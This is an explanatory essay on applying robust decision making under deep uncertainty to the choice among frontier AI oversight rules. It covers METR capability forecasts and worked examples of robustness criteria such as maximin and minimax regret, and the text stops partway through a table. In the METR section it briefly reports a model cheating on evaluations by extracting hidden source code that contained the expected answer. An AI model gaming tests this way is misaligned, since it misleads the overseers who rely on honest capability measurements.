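# Robust decision making under deep uncertainty for choosing AI oversight rules

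## The choice between oversight rules when no forecast is agreed

A legislature that wants to oversee frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has to choose a kind of rule before anyone knows how capable those models will become or how the companies that build them will react. Experts disagree about both. Decision making under deep uncertainty is a family of methods for such choices. Analysts test each candidate rule against many different futures and prefer rules that do acceptably in most of them, rather than following the usual practice of finding the best rule under one forecast. These methods have been used in water management, flood protection, energy and defence. Full computational studies of AI oversight are scarce or absent, so applying the methods to AI is still mostly a proposal.

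An oversight rule is a binding or voluntary requirement on developers of frontier AI. A reporting duty requires developers to tell a public body about matters such as serious incidents or the results of their own safety tests. Under a pre-release testing rule, they must check a model for dangerous capabilities before customers can use it. In an independent audit, an outside party checks whether the developer did what it claims or what the law requires. Licensing is the strictest option, since nobody may train or release a model above some threshold without official permission. Liability makes the developer pay for harm after its model causes it. The legislature can also pass no new rule, which leaves AI under the general law of fraud, negligence and product safety.

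A statute can combine several of these rules, but they are worthwhile under very different conditions. Licensing looks justified if the next generation of models can help someone build a weapon, and heavy-handed if capabilities level off. A reporting duty imposes little burden, but it does little good if the first serious incident is catastrophic. Liability works only if a court can trace the harm and the developer can pay for it.

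### Forecasting first, and how it goes wrong

Most policy analysts would start with a forecast. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the American research institute RAND, call this approach predict-then-act. The analyst lists the consequences each option could have, gives each consequence a value, weights the values by likelihood, and recommends the option with the highest weighted average. The weighted average for an option *a* is the sum of p(s) × u(a, s) over every possible state of the world *s*, where p(s) is the probability of that state and u(a, s) is the value of the consequences of *a* in that state. Lempert and colleagues accept that when the assumptions hold, formal decision analysis is the only logically consistent basis for a decision.

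People who disagree about p(s), the probability of each future, can prefer different rules even if they agree on everything else. In an invented example, AI capabilities grow either slowly or fast, and each rule gets a score from 0 to 100 in each future. Licensing scores 40 if growth is slow and 80 if it is fast, while a reporting duty scores 70 and 30. A legislator who puts the chance of fast growth at 30 per cent gets an expected score of 52 for licensing and 58 for reporting, so she votes for reporting. A colleague who puts it at 50 per cent gets 60 and 50, so he votes for licensing. Licensing has the higher expected score whenever the chance of fast growth is above 37.5 per cent, but nobody can measure that chance precisely enough to settle the choice between 30 and 50 per cent.

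Once everyone can see the probability at which the preferred rule changes, everyone has a motive to pick probabilities that support the position they already hold. Lempert and colleagues expected contending parties to do this in climate policy, where there are many decision makers and the data fit a wide range of futures. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes the result as gridlock, in which people argue over projections instead of solutions. According to *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005), this kind of uncertainty can defeat cost-benefit analysis altogether, and people then often do nothing or take steps that make the long-term outlook worse. Doing nothing is one of the options for AI oversight, so a stalled debate selects it by default.

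Agreement on a forecast can also do damage if the forecast is wrong. The 2013 RAND summary gives an example from outside AI. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers dropped terrorism cover for commercial property. In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which gave insurers a federal guarantee against very large losses if they offered cover for attacks of all sizes. When the Act came up for renewal in 2007, members of Congress wanted to know whether it cost taxpayers money or saved it. The answer depended partly on how much a future Congress would pay uninsured property owners. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had no way to represent this uncertainty, so they assumed a payment of zero and concluded that the Act would be costly.

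RAND's analysts let the payment range from nothing to 100 per cent of uninsured losses, varied 16 other inputs, and ran their model over thousands of combinations. Whether the Act saved money depended mostly on the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover and on the chance of an attack with losses above $40 billion, about twice those of September 11. Lempert and colleagues report that the two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any payment other than zero. This account comes from RAND, which was a party to the dispute. Still, the input that reversed the conclusion was how a later legislature would behave, and analysts of AI rules would also be tempted to fix that sort of political input at a convenient value.

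Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that, under complexity and deep uncertainty, experts who base their advice on predictions can often undermine trust as well as hinder good decisions.

### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

Some unknowns do not cause this problem. Since Frank Knight's work in 1921, economists have distinguished calculable risk from uncertainty, and for oversight rules it helps to divide uncertainty into two kinds.

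Risk means that people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Suppose developers file 1,000 incident reports in a year, 20 of them are false, and a regulator checks 100 at random. Standard probability theory is enough to calculate that the regulator has about an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one false report.

Ambiguity means that people agree on how something works and what could happen, but the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. For example, all parties may agree on what a test for a dangerous capability is for and what a miss would mean, but the test's short track record is compatible with a miss rate of 5 per cent or 30 per cent. More trials would narrow the range.

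Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, the model linking actions to outcomes or the probabilities of its inputs. For example, groups may disagree about whether licensing the release of models would make a catastrophe less likely. One group thinks the harm would come from careless release, which a licence can stop. Another thinks the danger arises while the developer uses the model internally, before it applies for a licence. A third expects licences to push development into countries that do not require them. Each group has a different causal account, and repeating the same test would not show which is right. An analyst could average the accounts only by giving each a weight, and the groups would dispute the weights.

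The definitions in the 2003 book and in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, the institute's current summary of the field, add a third kind of disagreement, about how to value the outcomes. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* also includes disagreement about where the boundaries of the system lie, which for AI might mean disagreement about whether to count a rule's effect on foreign developers. The narrower definition is enough here because the analysis can include disputes over values as measures of success.

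Analysts can still use probabilities. Lempert and colleagues would use them where measured frequencies exist, and otherwise late in an analysis, once only a few uncertainties still matter. They would then ask how much the assumed probabilities would have to change to alter the conclusion. In the example of the two legislators, that figure is 37.5 per cent, which is more useful to know than either legislator's guess.

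### Four lists

Before any modelling, the RAND group sorts what the parties know and dispute into four lists, labelled X, L, R and M, and calls this framing XLRM. The right-hand column below gives illustrative entries for an AI oversight rule. They do not come from a completed study.

| List | What goes in it | For an AI oversight rule |
|---|---|---|
| X: uncertainties | Factors outside the decision makers' control that may decide whether a policy works | How fast capabilities grow; whether dangerous ones show up in tests; how many developers reach the frontier, and in which countries; which companies back or fight the rule in five years |
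| L: policy levers | Near-term actions that decision makers can combine into a strategy | Which rule or mix of rules; the threshold at which it applies; the penalty; the date of review |
| R: relationships | How levers and uncertainties together produce outcomes | How testing changes the chance that a developer releases a dangerous model; how compliance costs change who stays in the market; how lobbying changes enforcement |
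| M: measures | The standards by which the parties rank outcomes | Serious harm avoided; cost to developers and users; useful products delayed; whether officials still enforce the rule after ten years |

A future combines one value for every factor in X with one version of R, which gives a full set of assumptions about everything the legislature does not control. Given a future and a choice of levers, an analyst can compute how well the rule does on each measure. The parties do not have to agree on the measures, because the analyst can score the rule by each party's standard and see where the results differ.

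Some items, such as company support, are hard to sort. The legislature does not control company support, which puts it under X, but a rule that exempts small developers will win over some of them, so the effect of the rule on its own support belongs under R. A model that omits this link will treat support as unaffected by the rule. In the terrorism insurance case, it was enough to let a political input vary, but for AI rules that input may also depend on the rule chosen.

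The 2003 book applies the framing to sustainable development. The uncertainties (X) included rates of economic growth, the speed at which innovation cuts pollution per unit of output, and the capabilities and values of future decision makers. The policy levers (L) were at first only a pollution tax, and later also included emission milestones that future governments could relax. The model of how these interact (R) was a small simulation called Wonderland, and the measures of success (M) were four measures that weighted rich countries, poor countries and the environment differently. A group of RAND experts stood in for the stakeholders. Lempert and colleagues said the analysis could not support real policy conclusions, chiefly because it considered so few levers. The same warning would apply to a first AI study that compared, say, licensing with no rule and left out the options in between.

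### Where the methods come from

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule for choosing without probabilities, which is to take the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Around 1950, Leonard Savage instead measured how far each option falls short of the best one available in the same circumstances. Decision theorists call this gap regret, and the corresponding rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

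RAND's measure of regret comes from Savage, who regarded choosing by regret as a rule of thumb for people who are vague about the probabilities. He warned that one very unlikely disaster can dominate the result, that a view counts the same whether one person or a thousand hold it, and that participants can manipulate the outcome by lying about the weight they give to different futures. Lying is a serious concern when some participants are companies with billions at stake. In response, Lempert and colleagues propose that analysts and stakeholders search together for strategies that do well across many expectations and values, and record the conditions under which the chosen strategy does badly. This procedure probably does not prevent lying, but it makes lies easier to spot because everyone can see which assumptions drive the result.

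For some decades these ideas had little effect on quantitative policy work. Predict-then-act decision analysis spread from the 1960s, and robustness was harder to compute than an optimum. Lempert and Popper date the change at RAND to the early 1990s, when they were working separately on problems that included climate change and the move of eastern Europe's communist societies to market economies. Analysts could not rely on past patterns for either problem. Their colleague Steven Bankes, a computer scientist, was asking what imperfect computer models were good for, particularly in planning for the next war rather than the last one. In 1993 he proposed exploratory modelling, which means running a model many times under different assumptions to see what follows from each, without claiming that any run is a forecast.

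The 2003 book combined these ideas. It recommends considering hundreds to millions of possible futures and working interactively with a computer to find strategies that are robust and adapt to new information. RAND's procedure became known as Robust Decision Making (RDM). Related methods developed around it, some for planning in stages and others for testing how wrong a best guess can be before a plan fails. *Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) covers RDM and these related methods in one volume.

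RDM differs from predict-then-act mainly in the order of work. Analysts start with a proposed rule, test it against many possible futures, and look for the conditions under which it succeeds or fails. They then return to the decision makers to see whether a changed rule would succeed in more of those futures. Lempert and colleagues describe this as running the analysis backward. The two legislators would then ask what they would have to believe to reject reporting and choose licensing, which they can discuss without first agreeing on what they do believe.

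### What "robust" promises

In the RAND work, a strategy is robust if it performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, judged by the standards of the different parties. A future is plausible if it doesn't contradict anything we now know.

A third rule in the invented example could be a reporting duty, with a licensing requirement that takes effect if test results pass a set level. Suppose it scores 55 if growth is slow and 60 if growth is fast. Neither legislator ranks it first. For the one who expects slow growth, it falls 1.5 points short of reporting, and for the other, 2.5 points short of licensing. But it never scores below 55, while licensing can fall to 40 and reporting to 30. Each legislator would therefore accept a slightly lower score than their favourite rule's in exchange for protection against being wrong. These numbers were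 chosen to make the mixed rule look attractive. A mixed rule can also be mediocre whether growth is slow or fast, so it has to be scored before anyone can tell. The choice of formula for "reasonably well" also matters, because different formulas can rank the same rules differently.

The case for calling a strategy robust is inductive. A computer searches for futures in which the strategy fails, and the case grows stronger the longer a serious search finds none. Lempert and colleagues are explicit that their methods cannot prove one strategy better than another in all possible futures. They also argue that a diverse enough set of futures will most likely contain a useful approximation of what actually happens, so whatever holds for every future in the set will also hold for the real one. That argument depends on the set being diverse enough, which nobody can check in advance. They concede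 this in effect when they say that the approach is most vulnerable to a set that is too narrow, and that no widely accepted standards existed for judging the software that generates it. Their practical advice is to err on the side of including futures that may turn out to be impossible. For an AI rule, that would mean keeping, for example, a future in which the most dangerous models are never released to the public and so never undergo a pre-release test, even if most participants think it far-fetched.

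Choosing a robust strategy still requires a judgement about values. Few strategies do well in every future by every standard, and Lempert and colleagues expect decision makers to end up trading some futures and some values against others. The analysis should show them clearly which futures and values their choice treats as unimportant.

Some decision makers should not want a robust strategy. Lempert and colleagues mention entrepreneurs who will risk much for great wealth, and leaders who think their nation has been wronged and see failure as missing a brief chance to overturn the established order. Such people care about the few futures with huge gains. A government that saw frontier AI as its one opportunity to overtake a rival would reason the same way, and could reasonably reject the third rule's steady 55 and 60.

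## Whether AI capabilities are deeply uncertain

Decision methods that don't rely on an agreed forecast are worth the trouble only if no forecast deserves agreement. The argument that this is true of frontier AI has three steps. First, forecasters disagree widely about how fast capabilities will grow. Second, they disagree about what drives the growth, so they have no common model to put better numbers into. If they had one, a range of probabilities would be enough. Third, no accepted procedure will settle these disagreements before a legislature has to choose a rule. If one could, the legislature could wait for the result.

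### Two growth rates from one measurement

Much of the argument about speed is based on the work of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR has more than a hundred test tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it timed skilled people on most of them. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success on a task from the time a person would need for it. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. METR stresses in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results, that the horizon measures difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much sooner than a person would.

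METR's first paper on the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration since 2024. After METR revised its tasks in 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, put current growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. A statute might easily last five years, in which time task length would grow about 380-fold at the slower rate and 100,000-fold at the faster one. The post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

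The newest measurements are too imprecise to show which rate holds. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with few tasks hard enough to establish its upper limit. The apparent acceleration could therefore be real or a statistical artefact. METR now warns that any value above 16 hours is unreliable.

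Cheating also makes capabilities harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted runs with cheating. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

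### Forecasts of different events

Some of the disagreement among forecasters is only apparent, because they are predicting different events. Their dates therefore can't be meaningfully averaged. The LessWrong post gives a median of three years to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people define in many ways. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, instead projected the length of software tasks that AI could complete, on a scale like METR's. By late 2026, AI would complete tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027, tasks that take people more than a year. Others try to predict when recursive self-improvement will occur, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors.

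In November 2026, two commentators compared the AI 2027 scenario with actual AI progress and reached opposite conclusions. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds progress far behind the scenario. Using data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's research work, he estimates that AI completes 80 per cent of tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates derived from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer, and those in the scenario are more than 100 times longer. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds progress several months ahead of the scenario, because he considers how much AI speeds up research as a whole. Both may be right, since AI can speed up research a good deal while people still check and finish most of its work.

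The choice of success rate also matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23 per cent in March. That puts the horizon for this work at around two hours for a 50 per cent success rate, compared with Naam's 16 minutes for an 80 per cent success rate. Success also varied by the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. A legislator who asks how long a task AI can handle therefore needs to specify the kind of task and the acceptable failure rate.

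Much uncertainty remains after this sorting. Naam's 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if AI performance on real work improves as fast as benchmark scores do, it would reach today's benchmark level in three years at the slower growth rate and in 18 months at the faster. Naam argues that it has improved much more slowly, though his comparison covers only June to October.

### No shared model of growth

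Forecasters disagree about the mechanism of AI progress, so an analyst can't represent the uncertainty with only a range of doubling times. METR fits an exponential curve because it matched the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR has seen no slowdown, but a curve that later levels off looks exponential in its early part, and METR notes that small differences in the data would imply wildly different ceilings for such a curve. No one can tell from the past record whether or when progress will plateau.

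The causes are also in dispute. METR had 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called that share very uncertain too. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that this cause would matter so much because a better model does more of the research, so the next one arrives sooner and does still more.

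Naam cites a rival explanation by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, though their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the cause. If growth depends on spending, it slows when the money runs short, whereas growth that feeds on itself could continue or speed up on a flat budget. The LessWrong writer offers a third explanation, in which a recent training method gave a boost that fades once the method takes up a sizeable share of computing.

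Even if everyone agreed on one mechanism, a regulator could not use a smooth trend to predict which abilities come next. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that a model's average error in training falls predictably as developers add data and computing power, but its ability to do a particular task can appear suddenly. This matters for a rule against help with weapons, because such a rule depends on a few particular tasks.

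*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) describes OECD scenarios for AI capabilities to 2030. They range from a plateau through slower progress to continued or accelerated growth. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, assigns them no probabilities and considers the evidence too weak to rule any out.

### Whether a legislature can wait

More data might settle some of these disputes, but the companies hold the evidence on causes. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's report, and it removed most of what METR considered most useful for its conclusions, on the grounds that this material could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. This part of the uncertainty comes partly from secrecy, and a reporting duty could reduce it.

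Public assessments are also hard to keep current. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by 30 countries, first appeared in January 2025. Its leaders had published an update by October, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year was too slow. Xavier takes the term "evidence dilemma" from the 2026 edition to describe how a government that acts early may fix a badly aimed rule in place, while one that waits may leave people exposed to harm. Karnofsky (2025) fears in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that the risks may already be too high by the time they are well understood.

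Kolt and colleagues add that the case for strong intervention can weaken as evidence improves. They give the example of border closures in a pandemic, which do the most good before anyone has complete information. The comparison assumes that harm from AI would spread in a similar way, which is disputed. It does show that waiting is also risky, though the parties disagree about how risky.

### The case for pooled forecasts

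People who prefer ordinary decision analysis can reply that disagreement is no reason to give up on probabilities. An analyst can ask many forecasters for the probability of a defined event by a defined date, average the answers and later score them against what happened. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The squared error of the average forecast equals the forecasters' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts, so the average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average.

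The two invented legislators put the probability of fast growth at 30 and 50 per cent, so their pooled forecast is 40 per cent. If growth is fast, the squared errors of their forecasts are 0.49 and 0.25, an average of 0.37, while the pooled forecast's is 0.36. At 40 per cent, licensing has an expected score of 56 and reporting 54, so the legislators would choose licensing if they voted on the pooled forecast. A legislature that ignores this forecast loses useful information, and some decision theorists would add that a robustness score has its own implicit probabilities.

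Averaging forecasts cancels errors that point in different directions, but not errors that all the forecasters share. Well-informed people have repeatedly made forecasts about AI that were too low. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the very hard mathematical problems in FrontierMath to resist AI for at least several years. Kolt and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model then solved over 25 per cent of them, up from 2 per cent for earlier models. According to thezvi, METR's team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Karnofsky claims more broadly that many prominent statements about what AI can't do soon proved false.

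This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because these are individual misjudgements and a large panel might have done better. Writers also have more reason to publish a surprise than a forecast that came true. Greenblatt's upper figure equals METR's lower one, so he may not have been wrong. Forecasters have also overestimated progress, at least if Naam is right about AI 2027, so simply moving every date earlier would not correct a pooled forecast.

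Forecasts of AI capabilities are harder to score than the case for pooling suggests. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40. By early March, she considered this forecast much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached an estimated 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But the confidence interval for that estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours, which includes the whole range from 15 to 40 hours. If the year-end measurements are as imprecise, METR would not be able to tell whether her forecast was good.

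A pool of scored forecasts is probably the best guide available for a question such as which benchmark score a model will reach next year, and an analyst of oversight rules should use it. But the legislature also has to know how much less likely a catastrophe would be under licensing than under a reporting duty. Only one of those two futures will happen, so forecasts about the other can never be scored.

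### Pricing catastrophes that have not happened

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to get usable probabilities for harms without a track record. Its precedent is the federal terrorism insurance programme, whose cost RAND's analysts had examined. The US Treasury sends insurers detailed stories about fictional attacks, and the insurers have to estimate their losses. One story describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and it specifies the street corner, wind speed and wind direction.

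For AI, an agency would commission one group to write such a story, setting out who does what, in which order and with what help from an AI system. In the paper's example, a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it through 20 New York subway cars. A separate group of underwriters would estimate how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost. The agency would combine their figures with those for events that have already happened, publish the result and commission another story.

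The mathematics comes from insurance. If an event occurs on average λ times a year and costs ξ each time, the expected annual loss is λ × ξ, and the agency adds up this figure for all events. An analyst who relies on history alone notices an imagined risk only with some probability π, and so on average underestimates the loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. Suppose the underwriters expect an event once in 200 years at a cost of $40 billion, or $200 million a year. An analyst with a one in four chance of noticing it would leave out an average of $150 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues would continue with new stories as long as the expected gain from the next round exceeds its cost.

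Separating the job of writing stories from the job of estimating their frequency is meant to restrain exaggeration. A frightening story can push the total past the point where a regulator would ban a technology, especially in the early rounds, but underwriters who did not write the story can give it a very low frequency. This safeguard works only if the underwriters grow more sceptical as the stories grow more extreme. If both groups share the same fears, the procedure turns those fears into official numbers.

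Carpenter and colleagues offer no empirical test, and their formula shows less than it seems to because it measures the ordinary analyst's error against the underwriters' estimates, which it assumes are right on average. When they allow for mistakes in those estimates, they assume that the mistakes average out to zero, although no real event exists to correct them. The Treasury's exercise is also mainly about what an attack would cost if it occurred, and insurers know a lot about property values in Atlanta. For AI, the most bitter disagreement is about how often the catastrophe would happen, and the precedent gives little help with that question.

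The model has other gaps, most of which Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. It treats catastrophes as independent, although one discovered weakness could set off a series of attacks. A misaligned AI system might choose exactly the harm that nobody had written about. Some events will stay unimagined no matter how many stories the agency orders, and people who have priced a hundred scenarios may underrate the events they left out. Still, the stories are useful even to a legislature that distrusts the prices, because it can test an oversight rule against the future each one describes. A good story also shows the step at which somebody could have intervened.

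### What is deep and what is ordinary

Probability works well for describing what a given model does on a given set of tasks. METR runs each task six times and can calculate success rates and margins of error, provided it catches any cheating by the model. Ordinary insurance methods can also estimate the costs of many imagined disasters, once someone has specified them in detail. For benchmark performance over the next year or so, the evidence supports a range of probabilities, which makes this a case of ambiguity. The range has to be wide and updated several times a year.

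How AI capabilities will change over the life of a statute is deeply uncertain. It depends on whether AI has begun to speed up AI research, and the people best placed to judge that disagree or can't publish their evidence. More precise benchmarks would not solve the separate problem of inferring from test results what AI can do outside the test.

Uncertainty about AI's effects on society is probably deeper than uncertainty about its capabilities. Nordström (2021) observes in *AI under great uncertainty* that people can often foresee roughly how a technology will develop but miss its effects on society, as happened with the telephone and the internet. She writes about narrower systems in public administration, but the observation applies here too. A forecaster who correctly predicted every time horizon until 2031 would still not know who would misuse the models, or whether a licence would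 stop them.

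## Ways to score a rule across many futures

Once an analyst has scored every oversight rule in every future, the legislature has a row of numbers for each rule and still has to choose a rule. A robustness criterion is a formula that turns each row into a single number. Many such formulas exist, and they can rank different rules first even when everyone accepts the scores.

*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) breaks these formulas into three steps. The analyst first decides what to record for each future (the score, the shortfall from a benchmark, or pass or fail), then which futures to use, and finally how to combine the results.

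An invented example shows how much these decisions matter. AI progress is either slow or fast, and the companies that build frontier models are either united against the rule or split over it. The legislature can choose a reporting duty, licensing, or "triggered audits", which become compulsory once a developer's models pass a set capability level. Scores run from 0 to 100, higher is better, and they are unrelated to the two legislators' scores earlier.

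| Rule | Slow, united | Slow, split | Fast, united | Fast, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting only | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Licensing | 30 | 60 | 35 | 100 |
| Triggered audits | 50 | 55 | 35 | 75 |

The numbers are based on the idea that a reporting duty requires too little of developers for opposition to affect it much, but achieves less when progress is fast. Licensing does very well if progress is fast and some large developers help make it work, but badly if the whole industry fights it. Triggered audits are not the best rule in any of the four futures.

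### Averages and worst cases

The most familiar criterion is the average score. If there are n futures and u(a, s) is the score of rule a in future s, then

average(a) = (1/n) × Σ u(a, s), with the sum over all futures s.

Licensing averages 56.25, triggered audits 53.75 and reporting 50, so a legislature that goes by the average chooses licensing. This is the weighted average used in predict-then-act, with equal weight on every future. The usual defence of equal weights is Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which holds that someone with no reason to think one future more likely than another should treat them all as equally likely.

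But the weights are equal only relative to a particular list of futures. Suppose a colleague points out that a united industry could fight a rule either in court or by lobbying, and the analyst splits each "united" future into two with the same scores as the original. With six futures, licensing's average drops to 48.3, and reporting and triggered audits tie for first place at 50, even though nobody has learned anything about AI or politics. Every criterion that averages or counts futures is vulnerable to this problem.

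Wald's criterion, maximin, avoids it. The legislature takes the oversight rule with the highest value of

worst(a) = the minimum of u(a, s) over all s.

Reporting never scores below 40, triggered audits never below 35 and licensing never below 30. Maximin therefore ranks reporting first, triggered audits second and licensing third, which reverses their ranking by average score. Splitting a future in two does not change the maximin ranking.

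With worst-case scoring, a single bad future can decide everything. Reporting beats triggered audits here because it scores 5 points higher if progress is fast and the industry is united, a future in which every oversight rule does poorly. If progress is fast and the industry splits, reporting scores 35 points lower. Anderson and Zachary (2022) object to this kind of result in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*. They argue that if some disaster makes every option look terrible, worst-case scoring can base the whole decision on a tiny difference within the disaster and ignore large differences everywhere else.

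Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between the best and the worst case:

Hurwicz(a) = α × best(a) + (1 − α) × worst(a),

where best(a) is the rule's highest score and α is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses the decision maker's optimism. In the example, reporting gets 40 + 20α, licensing 30 + 70α and triggered audits 35 + 40α. Reporting comes first if α is below 0.2 and licensing if it is above. Triggered audits never win. A legislature would thus swing from the mildest rule to the strictest at quite a low level of optimism, and it's hard to see how it would establish whether its own α is 0.1 or 0.3. Software can hide the choice altogether. In *rapid.robustness.metrics package*, a code library for these calculations, α is 0.5 unless the user changes it, and at 0.5 licensing leads with 65. The formula also ignores everything between the extremes, so even a run of 10,000 futures contributes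 only two scores for each rule.

### Regret

Savage's regret, for rule a in future s, is

r(a, s) = the highest score that any rule gets in s − u(a, s).

His criterion, minimax regret, selects the rule with the smallest maximum regret. The best available scores in the four futures are 60, 60, 40 and 100. Reporting's regret is zero in the first three futures and 60 in the last. Licensing's largest regret is 30, when progress is slow and the industry is united. Triggered audits have regrets of 10, 5, 5 and 25, so the criterion selects them even though they are not the best rule in any future.

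Compared with maximin, regret gives little weight to futures in which the choice hardly matters. If progress is fast and the industry united, no rule has a regret above 5. Anderson and Zachary see this as one of the criterion's two main attractions for planners. The other is that a public body can follow a clear procedure without assigning probabilities, which protects it from accusations of favouritism when its decision makes or loses money for particular firms. They report that Britain's National Grid used minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", to decide each year which reinforcements of the electricity network to start. They also ran a small test of three options in two equally likely futures, with independent random costs between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.329 under minimax regret and 0.343 under the worst-case rule, a difference of about 4 per cent.

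Under minimax regret, the legislature's choice still depends on only a few futures. In the example, slightly changing the scores in the future with slow progress and a split industry would not affect the choice. Anderson and Zachary prove a general result for decisions that set n adjustable numbers. They assume that any blend of two permitted settings is also permitted, that a blend is never worse in any future than the worse of the two, and that the best setting is always unique. Then at most n + 1 futures determine the answer, however many the analyst includes. For example, if a legislature only had to set the amount of computing power above which a developer needs a licence, at most two futures would determine the threshold under these conditions, even if it considered 10,000. Planners who adopt the method to avoid arbitrary probabilities may therefore end up relying on an equally arbitrary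 choice of futures. Some analysts use the 90th percentile of regret instead of the maximum, which disregards the worst tenth of futures but still relies on a single value.

The criterion can also give different answers depending on whether a legislature votes on provisions separately or together. Anderson and Zachary illustrate this with two identical projects, which could just as well be two safeguards in an AI statute. Adopting a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary brings a loss of 3, and omitting one that turns out to be needed brings a loss of 4. If the legislature votes on each safeguard separately, it passes both, because 3 is less than 4. If it votes on them as a package, the largest possible loss is 6 with both, 8 with neither and 4 with only one. So it passes one and rejects the other, although the two don't interact. A cautious legislature might like this as a hedge, but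 it should at least know that the formula produced it.

### Good enough in how many futures

The economist Herbert Simon observed that people often look for an option that meets their requirements instead of the best one. The matching criterion counts the futures in which a rule reaches a threshold t:

share(a) = (number of futures in which u(a, s) ≥ t) / n.

The number of passes out of four depends heavily on t.

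| Threshold | Reporting only | Licensing | Triggered audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 60 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Triggered audits pass most often when the threshold is 50, and reporting passes most often when it is 40. At 60, reporting and licensing tie, and triggered audits come last. The example gives no basis for choosing among these thresholds, and a participant who has seen the scores can argue for the one that suits them.

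McPhail and colleagues recommend thresholds where the decision maker faces a real constraint, such as a city that must not run out of water or a programme that must stay within a fixed budget. Oversight rules have few constraints this firm, though a regulator's budget is one. "Serious harm avoided" becomes a firm constraint only after someone has specified how much harm is too much, which is a large part of what the parties disagree about.

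A count also treats all failures alike. At a threshold of 50, a score of 49 is as bad as a score of 0. A year of delayed AI products and an AI catastrophe could each count as one failed future. Setting a separate threshold for each measure, a method called multivariate satisficing, helps with this. A rule then passes in a future only if it keeps harm below one limit, costs below another and delays below a third, and the analyst can report which limit it broke. This method also makes a single score unnecessary. To use the scale from 0 to 100 in the example, somebody must first decide how much delay is worth how much safety.

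### A rejected option that changes the winner

Suppose the companies offer to run their own certification body. This industry certifier scores 88 if progress is slow and the industry split, and 20 in each of the other futures. Its average is 37 and its worst score is 20. It loses to licensing at every value of α, and it doesn't rank first at any threshold in the table above. The legislature has no reason to choose it. But it raises the best available score with slow progress and a split industry from 60 to 88, so every other rule's regret in that future rises by 28.

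| Regret of each rule | Slow, united | Slow, split | Fast, united | Fast, split | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
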